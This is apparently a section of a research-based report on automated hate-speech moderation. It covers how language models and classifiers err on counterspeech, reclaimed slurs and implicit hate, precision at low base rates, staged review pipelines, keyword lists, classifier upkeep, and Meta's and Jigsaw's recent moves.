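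*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* reports the errors that three small language models made on HateCheck, the set of short test cases described earlier. The researchers gave the models various definitions of hate speech but no examples. The table shows error rates averaged across the definitions.

| HateCheck cases | Correct decision | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
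| Counterspeech that quotes hate | Pass | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | Pass | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Pass | 71% | 5% | 48% |
| Neutral statements naming a group | Pass | 8% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Implicit derogation | Flag | 5% | 42% | 29% |
| Hateful slurs | Flag | 5% | 39% | 18% |

Llama 3 missed little hate but flagged most of the counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. Mistral allowed nearly all the reclaimed slurs but missed many hateful ones, so it may have tended not to flag slurs of any kind. The two models seem to differ much as one classifier would at two thresholds, with Llama 3 producing more false flags and Mistral missing more hate.

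Moving a threshold probably would not fix the false positives on posts that quote hate in order to condemn it. Mistral flagged 77% of these posts but only 58% of the implicit insults. Flan-T5 flagged 85% and 71%, respectively, and Llama 3 flagged about 95% of both. If a model is at least as likely to flag a condemning quotation as an implicit insult, making it stricter to catch more insults will probably also flag more of those quotations.

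### What changing the definition did

The same researchers tested whether a better definition of hate speech could help. They added one clause saying that hate speech can be implicit and another exempting attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. The table groups the HateCheck cases into broader categories. "Misleading innocent cases" include counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and abuse of people outside protected groups, and "indirect hate" includes implicit insults and hateful questions.

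| Model | Error | No definition | With implicit-hate clause | With exemption | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Misleading innocent cases flagged | 48% | 67% | 54% | 60% |
| Llama 3 | Indirect hate missed | 2% | 0.4% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral | Misleading innocent cases flagged | 35% | 28% | 23% | 26% |
| Mistral | Indirect hate missed | 19% | 16% | 27% | 22% |

For Mistral, the definition with the implicit-hate clause reduced both false flags and missed indirect hate. The exemption reduced false flags further but made the model miss more indirect hate. The implicit-hate clause helped Llama 3 find another 1% of the indirect hate, but the share of misleading innocent cases it flagged rose by almost 20 percentage points. Llama 3 did best on the innocent cases with no definition, perhaps because it had seen HateCheck during training.

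A clause copied from another forum's prompt may not have the same effect on a different model. The exemption also didn't cover counterspeech. Its benefit may have come mostly from the cases it did cover, such as insults aimed at an individual, so the experiment doesn't show what a clause about quotation would do.

### Newer models on HateCheck

Current models do far better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They scored between 95% and 97% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases flagged and the share of innocent cases passed. HateCheck has been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

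MiniMax still wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 cases that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations noted that the derogatory words were quoted but still gave them as the reason for flagging the text. If those explanations reflect how the model decided, a rule permitting such quotations would help more than better recognition of them.

All four models made the same mistake on 26 cases, compared with about three if their errors were independent. Of these 26 posts, 24 abused an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but a forum that bans all personal abuse would want to flag them. Evaluators who borrow a test set should relabel it under their own rules, or they will count correct decisions as false positives.

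Wang and Song also compared how the models treated different groups. HateCheck has 421 templates that appear with the names of all seven groups, so the sentences in each set differ only in the name. For each group, the researchers calculated

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups

on the same templates. GLM had wrongly flagged 10.4% of all innocent cases about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical sentences, the excess was only 3.6 percentage points. Of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people, eight were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. The larger gap therefore came mostly from reclaimed slurs, and GLM was not nearly as biased against neutral mentions of Black people as it had seemed.

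For missed hate, by contrast, the gap remained when the sentences were identical. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek did so 4.4 points more often. The models tended to describe hostility to women as personal dislike, even when they labeled the same words about another group hate speech.

Adding HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps for women to 6.7 and 2.6 points, changes small enough to be due to chance. For immigrants, it raised Hy4's excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4's output gave this as the reason for some of the misses.

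A forum can run the same test by swapping the names in its own cases. "Lorvians fear another flood" and "Pensioners fear another flood" should both pass. "Lorvians ruin every street" and "Pensioners ruin every street" should get the same label if the rules protect both groups. Testing only the harmless pair would miss the kind of gap that Wang and Song found for women.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder to test because even members of the targeted group disagree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs used against Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Twenty-one people from these communities judged how the writers used the slurs and whether they themselves would report the posts as hate speech. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.06 for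 the slur against Black people, 0.15 for LGBTQ people and 0.21 for women.

Asking annotators to assume the writer belonged to the group hardly improved agreement, which was still only 0.18 on whether to report a post. The annotators came from networks of AI researchers and received no training, so other members of these communities might agree more or less. Still, a majority vote among people who disagree this much is an unreliable standard for judging a classifier.

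Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used these majority votes to test eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, which Google is retiring. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. A system that labeled a random half of the posts as reclaimed would agree with the annotators on 50% of them. If a system that labeled half of the posts as reclaimed agreed with the annotators on 65%, kappa would be (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

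The systems' agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the slur against Black people, nearly all the kappas were below zero, meaning less agreement than chance would predict. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

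WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AI2, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots. It has no way to report that a slur is reclaimed, so Chance and Chang counted any "harmful" verdict as "derogatory". The result is weak evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job, but a forum that used it to judge posts with these slurs would have suppressed all the reclaimed ones.

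The wording of the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. When the annotators labeled how the slur was used, they assumed that the writer belonged to the targeted group. Only the longer prompt mentioned this assumption, so the models that improved with it may have benefited from that information as much as from the definitions. Llama 3 and WildChat did worse with the longer prompt.

The experiment with ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, shows how an exemption can appear to work better than it does. ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input and estimates the probability that a post violates it. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They conclude that ShieldGemma had become more lenient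 without getting better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

This conclusion may be slightly too harsh, since the probability fell twice as much for reclaimed uses as for derogatory ones. But the rise in F1 doesn't refute it. Because 59% of the posts were reclaimed, a program that labeled every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's score with the exemption. One could settle the question by comparing how many derogatory posts ShieldGemma caught before and after the change, at the same false positive rate on reclaimed posts.

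Most of these systems, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, date from 2024, so the 2026 study doesn't show how the best models of its year handle reclaimed slurs. Newer models may interpret the text better, but they still can't determine who wrote a post if neither the post nor the prompt contains that information.

### Remedies with measured effects

For counterspeech, the simplest remedy is to explain in the prompt that mentioning harmful words is different from using them. Gligorić and colleagues found that such prompts significantly reduced errors in the GPT models they tested. The forum could combine this explanation with paired examples, such as an insult and a reply that quotes it.

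Adding difficult innocent posts to the training data can also help, as the DynaHate classifier's few false flags on HateCheck suggest. But it may not help with kinds of innocent post that the data lacks, such as plain negative statements about groups, most of which a classifier trained on DynaHate flagged. The forum should therefore reserve some kinds of innocent post for testing only.

A forum can train a separate classifier to recognise reclaimed slurs and exempt the posts it selects. In February 2026, 19 teams took part in MultiPRIDE, a contest to identify reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in tweets. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), an account of one entry, names three obstacles: little data, far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses, and differences between languages and cultures.

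*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports results for a small classifier trained on 657 to 814 tweets per language.

| Language | Recall on reclaimed uses | Precision | F1 | Other tweets wrongly called reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 30% | 0.31 | 7% |
| Spanish | 88% | 37% | 0.52 | 27% |
| Italian | 76% | 85% | 0.81 | 3% |

In Italian, an exemption based on this classifier would protect three-quarters of the reclaimed uses, and most of the tweets it exempted would be reclaimed uses. In English, it would protect only a third, and 70% of the exempted tweets would not be reclaimed uses. In Spanish, it would protect most reclaimed uses but also exempt more than a quarter of the other tweets. Some of the exempted tweets that aren't reclaimed uses would still be harmless, so these figures don't show how much abuse the exemption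 would let through.

The classifier might do better with more information. The contest offered a version that included the authors' profiles, but the reported results don't show whether profiles would help. The researchers deleted emoji, which can signal a friendly tone.

Sending posts the classifier is unsure about to a human reviewer works only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's tests, confidence scores separated right from wrong answers well for GLM and DeepSeek, but MiniMax's confidence was at least 90% for 84% of its mistakes. A forum using MiniMax would do better to choose posts for review by their content, for example by reviewing every post that contains a reclaimable slur or a quotation.

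There is little published evidence for choosing among these remedies. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, so at most 17 did both. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to include fairness tests. But even a full fairness analysis does not necessarily compare the classifier with a keyword list on the same posts, so a forum will usually have to count its new false positives itself.

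After each fix, the forum should count again how many innocent posts it flags, and also test abusive posts that resemble the ones it has just exempted. For example, a rule that protects counterspeech should still catch "I would never call Lorvians vermin, but put your bins out late on Mill Street and see who comes."

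## Running lists and classifiers on live traffic

Abuse is rare on most platforms, so a filter that does well in a test can still flag mostly innocent posts on live traffic. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 1% of them abusive. A classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 8,000 of the 10,000 abusive posts and 19,800 of the 990,000 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, is

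8,000 / (8,000 + 19,800) = 29%

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would flag only 990 innocent posts, and precision would be 89%. The table shows how much precision depends on the base rate, with recall fixed at 80%.

| Share of posts that are abusive | Precision at a 2% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 29% | 89% |
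| 0.1% | 4% | 44% |

In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false flags would also lower recall. If recall fell to 40% at the 0.1% rate, precision on the original million posts would be 80%.

An operator who wants a certain precision can calculate the highest false positive rate that allows it:

f = r × π × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − π))

where r is recall, π is the base rate and P is the precision wanted. For 90% precision at 80% recall and a 1% base rate, f is 0.09%. By the 3/n rule of thumb, it would take about 3,300 innocent posts with no false flags to show that a classifier is probably that good.

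Few published results come close. NV-Embed, the best of the fine-tuned classifiers compared earlier, flagged 14% of innocent tweets at 80% recall, though those tweets came from hate groups' accounts and are harder to judge than ordinary ones. On random Bluesky posts, the results for Gemini 3.5 imply a false positive rate of about 1.5% at 67% recall. If those rates held where 1% of posts were abusive, its precision would be about 31%.

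### A random day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate speech detectors on randomly chosen tweets. They drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English, from a collection of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about 375 million. Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets. The share that was hateful averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

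The researchers tested Google's Perspective, two small language models and fine-tuned classifiers that anyone could download in August 2024. They measured average precision, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. The mean was 87.2% on the HateCheck test cases, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Part of that fall comes from the base rate. A program that scored posts at random would have an average precision of about 69% on the English version of HateCheck, where 69% of cases are hateful, but only about 0.7% on the random tweets. The detectors therefore ranked the random tweets much better than chance. But moderators using them would still get many false flags or miss many hateful posts, because no detector had both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

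Many of the false positives were offensive tweets, which made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. A forum that bans all insults would count many of those flags as correct. Other false positives quoted hate speech, and some were replies that the annotators couldn't judge without the parent tweet.

Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much work human moderators would have if they reviewed every flagged tweet:

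share of posts to review = recall × base rate / precision

Reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day for English. About 0.4% of English tweets were hateful, so if that review caught 80% of them, moderators would read about 31 tweets for each hateful one they found.

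Newer systems would probably need less review. The language models in the test had only 8 billion weights, and the prompt did not define hate. Each model judged a tweet three times, and its score was the share of "hateful" answers, so only four scores were possible, which made tweets hard to rank. The finding that fine-tuned classifiers beat prompting is therefore weak evidence about current models. Tonneau and colleagues also point out that platforms have private models, user reports and banned-word lists, which may catch more hate for the same amount of review.

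The results do not separate implicit from explicit hate. However, annotators had disagreed on an unusually large share of the hateful tweets that the detectors ranked below the top 1%, and implicit hate is often hard to agree on.

### A threshold for each action

A platform can remove a flagged post, show it to fewer people or send it to a moderator. A mistake does more harm with some of these actions than with others, so each action needs its own threshold. Suppose that acting on an abusive post does b units of good and acting on an innocent one does c units of harm. If p is the probability that a post is abusive, acting does more good than harm when

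p > c / (b + c)

If the harm of wrongly removing a post is nine times the benefit of removing an abusive one, the platform should remove posts automatically only when p, the probability that a post is abusive, is above 90%. Reducing a post's reach does less harm, so the platform might do it whenever p is above 50%. Human review mainly takes moderators' time, and they may be willing to read ten posts to find one that is abusive.

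The table groups the million posts from the first example into bands by score. The counts are invented, but a platform can estimate its own by labelling a random sample from each band.

| Score | Abusive posts | Innocent posts | Share abusive | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 3,000 | 150 | 95% | Remove and allow an appeal |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 67% | Reduce reach and review soon |
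| 0.50 to 0.80 | 2,000 | 18,150 | 10% | Leave up and review |
| Below 0.50 | 2,000 | 970,200 | 0.2% | None, apart from audits |

With a single threshold of 0.50, the classifier would wrongly remove 19,800 posts. It now removes 150 of those posts automatically, but moderators have to read 24,650 posts a day. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 137 hours, or 17 eight-hour shifts.

The shares are averages, and a post that scores 0.81 is less likely to be abusive than one that scores 0.94, so the platform should check the posts just above each threshold separately. It should also tell members when it reduces a post's reach, because they may not notice and can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

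### Checking posts in stages

Running a large language model on every post can be too expensive and slow, so many platforms check posts in stages. A blocklist and a small classifier screen every post and clear most of them. A language model then checks the uncertain ones, and people decide the cases that are still in doubt. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* recommends keeping language models for grey areas such as sarcasm and complex harassment.

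OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for some chatbot content, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then reviews it. The second stage doesn't always need the most expensive model. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, suggests that mid-sized models can handle most routine cases.

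*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives TikTok's figures for a two-stage system that checks videos. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known risky examples and filters out 97.5% of the traffic. A large model that can interpret video then judges the rest. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more automatic actions. It used 1.5% of the computing needed to run the large model on every video.

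The weakness of this arrangement is that later stages never see the posts cleared by the first one. Overall recall is

recall of the first stage × recall of the second stage on the posts it receives

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 abusive posts are explicit and 4,000 are implicit. The first stage passes on 90% of the explicit posts but only 40% of the implicit ones, and the language model catches 90% of the abuse it receives.

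| Abuse | Posts | Sent to the language model | Flagged in the end | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 6,000 | 5,400 | 4,860 | 81% |
| Implicit | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,440 | 36% |
| All | 10,000 | 7,000 | 6,300 | 63% |

An evaluator who tests only the language model, on the posts it receives, will conclude that the system catches 90% of implicit abuse. The full system catches only 36%, because the first stage misses much of the same abuse as a keyword list. TikTok's offline test has this limitation. The researchers drew their 50,000 test videos from those the first stage had sent on, so the scores don't count violations that the first stage missed. They acknowledge that it may miss some.

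Two stages can also reduce false positives. If the first stage passes 43,000 innocent posts to the language model and the model flags 2% of them, the system wrongly flags 860 posts and has a precision of 88%. But these posts, such as counterspeech, are the innocent ones that most resemble abuse, so the model may make more mistakes on them than on ordinary posts. If it flagged 10% of them, the system would wrongly flag 4,300 posts and its precision would be 59%.

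To estimate how much abuse the first stage misses, the platform can send a random sample of cleared posts to the language model. In the example, the first stage clears 950,000 posts, 3,000 of them abusive. A sample of 20,000 would contain about 63 abusive posts. If the language model caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, reviewers would need to read only about 460 posts to confirm 57 misses. They should also read some of the sampled posts that the model did not flag, because it may overlook the same abuse as the first stage.

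*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to save money, which is to filter out most ads, group the rest by similarity and have a language model review one from each group. This cut the number of reviews more than 1,000-fold and doubled recall compared with an older model. On a forum, grouping would work well for copies of the same threat but would be risky for "Lorvians are scum" and "Stop saying that Lorvians are scum", which need opposite decisions despite sharing most of their words.

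Putting many posts in one prompt can lower recall. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. Recall fell as the lists grew longer, and the models found implicit harm less reliably than explicit harm. But lists reduced over-flagging. When Llama 3 judged the *Latent Hatred* tweets one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. When it judged them in lists, the share it flagged was closer to 38%.

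### Why platforms still use lists

Keyword lists are fast and cost almost nothing to run. They also always produce the same result for the same text, and a moderator can tell a member which word triggered the filter. If dozens of accounts start pasting the same threat, a moderator can block its wording within minutes.

Prompted models can also change quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that OpenAI can update a written policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. But the effects of an edited policy are harder to predict than those of a new list entry. In the retrieval experiment described earlier, removing one group from a policy changed decisions about other groups. A new list entry affects only the posts that contain it, so moderators can search last month's posts to see exactly what it would have flagged.

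Automatic blocking suits only words and phrases with few innocent uses. For other words, the platform can use the list to choose posts for closer review. The code word from the earlier example has 200 abusive and 9,800 innocent uses a month. If the platform sends all 10,000 posts to a language model that catches 80% of the abuse and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent posts, the model will flag 160 abusive posts and 196 innocent ones, for a precision of 45%. Sending every post that contains the word to the model can also catch abuse that the first-stage classifier would have cleared.

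A classifier can also use a list as an input. In 2020, Koufakou, Pamungkas and colleagues presented HurtBERT, which combined BERT with features from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words. It beat plain BERT in many of their tests, both on datasets it was trained on and on others. But the lexicon adds little about a post that contains none of its words, so this method mainly helps with explicit abuse.

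A list used with a language model can hold explanations as well as words. When a post contains a listed code word, the system can add the word's glossary entry to the prompt, and the model can then classify whether the writer meant it as code. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* notes that new slang terms can be added this way without retraining.

### Upkeep

Members invent new codes and argue about new topics, so the platform has to keep measuring what its system misses. The simplest check is to have people read a random sample of unflagged posts every month. In the two-stage example, 3,700 abusive posts remain among about 993,000 unflagged ones, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about 19. If the next month's sample contained 34, the system would probably have become worse, though chance alone would produce a change that large about 5% of the time. Detecting smaller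 changes would require a larger sample or several months of data.

Moderators can look for new codes in the abusive posts found in these audits and in user reports. They can also watch for a sudden rise in the use of an ordinary word by members whose posts the platform has removed.

Moderators then choose between editing the list, changing the prompt and retraining the classifier. For a single new code, a list entry or an example in the prompt is usually enough. Retraining makes more sense when the audits keep finding varied abuse that the classifier misses. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model. The new training data should include posts from the random audits, because a classifier trained only on posts that the old system flagged will not learn from the abuse that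 system missed.

After each change, the platform should rerun its false-positive tests. It can also run the new version alongside the old one for a few days without acting on the new decisions, then have people read a sample of the posts where the two disagree. Even a 0.2% disagreement rate affects 2,000 posts in a million.

A vendor may also change a model without telling its customers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates to Perspective came without version numbers or disclosure. After such an update, a threshold of 0.8 could flag more or fewer posts than before. The platform can detect these changes by scoring the same few thousand posts every week and comparing the results.

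### What platforms do now

Perspective, which is run by Google's Jigsaw unit, will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to more capable AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw is not offering to help customers move to another service. Customers who switch will have to set new thresholds, because another classifier's scores will not mean the same thing.

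In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to moderate its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers in early tests, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also reported that it found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that user reports of accounts impersonating celebrities fell by 80%.

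None of these figures is about hate speech. Meta (2026) says the systems can adapt to slang, emoji meanings and fast-changing code words, but gives no measurements of this. It also does not define the "rate of mistakes" for sexual solicitation, which could mean the share of innocent posts removed or the share of removals that were wrong.

The change seems to have moved quickly. Meta told Axios that AI was doing half of its content review by June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline exaggerates the plan, because the 90% refers to review work for specific content formats, not to staff. The Financial Times reported that AI would take over more than 90% of that work by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

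In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rules. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports their complaint that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, on average. These gains are much smaller than the early one for sexual solicitation, so that result was probably better than most. Results for implicit hate, which Meta hasn't reported separately, could also be worse than the average.

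In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results and allow independent oversight. They gave no error rates either. In October the Board began studying moderation with language models, and it has had early, confidential access to Meta's system for the study. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for evidence on how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and on when they should pass a post to a person.

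Digital-rights groups object to how much power platforms give these systems. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), York and McSherry (2026) argue that automated moderation removes too much lawful speech and does the most harm to marginalised groups and speakers of less common languages. They accept that it can spare people reading horrific material, and that models may become more accurate.

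One of their examples comes from leaked Meta documents. In EFF's words, algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This probably means 77% of the deletions were wrong, since a system that deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic on the platform. Even a low false positive rate could lead to this. For example, if one post in 1,000 was terrorist content and the algorithms caught 80% of it, wrongly deleting 0.27% of the other posts would make 77% of deletions wrong.

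EFF wants automated systems to help human moderators, not replace them, and wants companies to audit the systems regularly for bias. Meta responds to such concerns by saying that people still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, and that it uses a new system only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods. They differ most clearly on appeals. EFF says human moderators should decide all of them. In its March documents, Meta promises a human decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, but not when someone appeals a decision about a single post.
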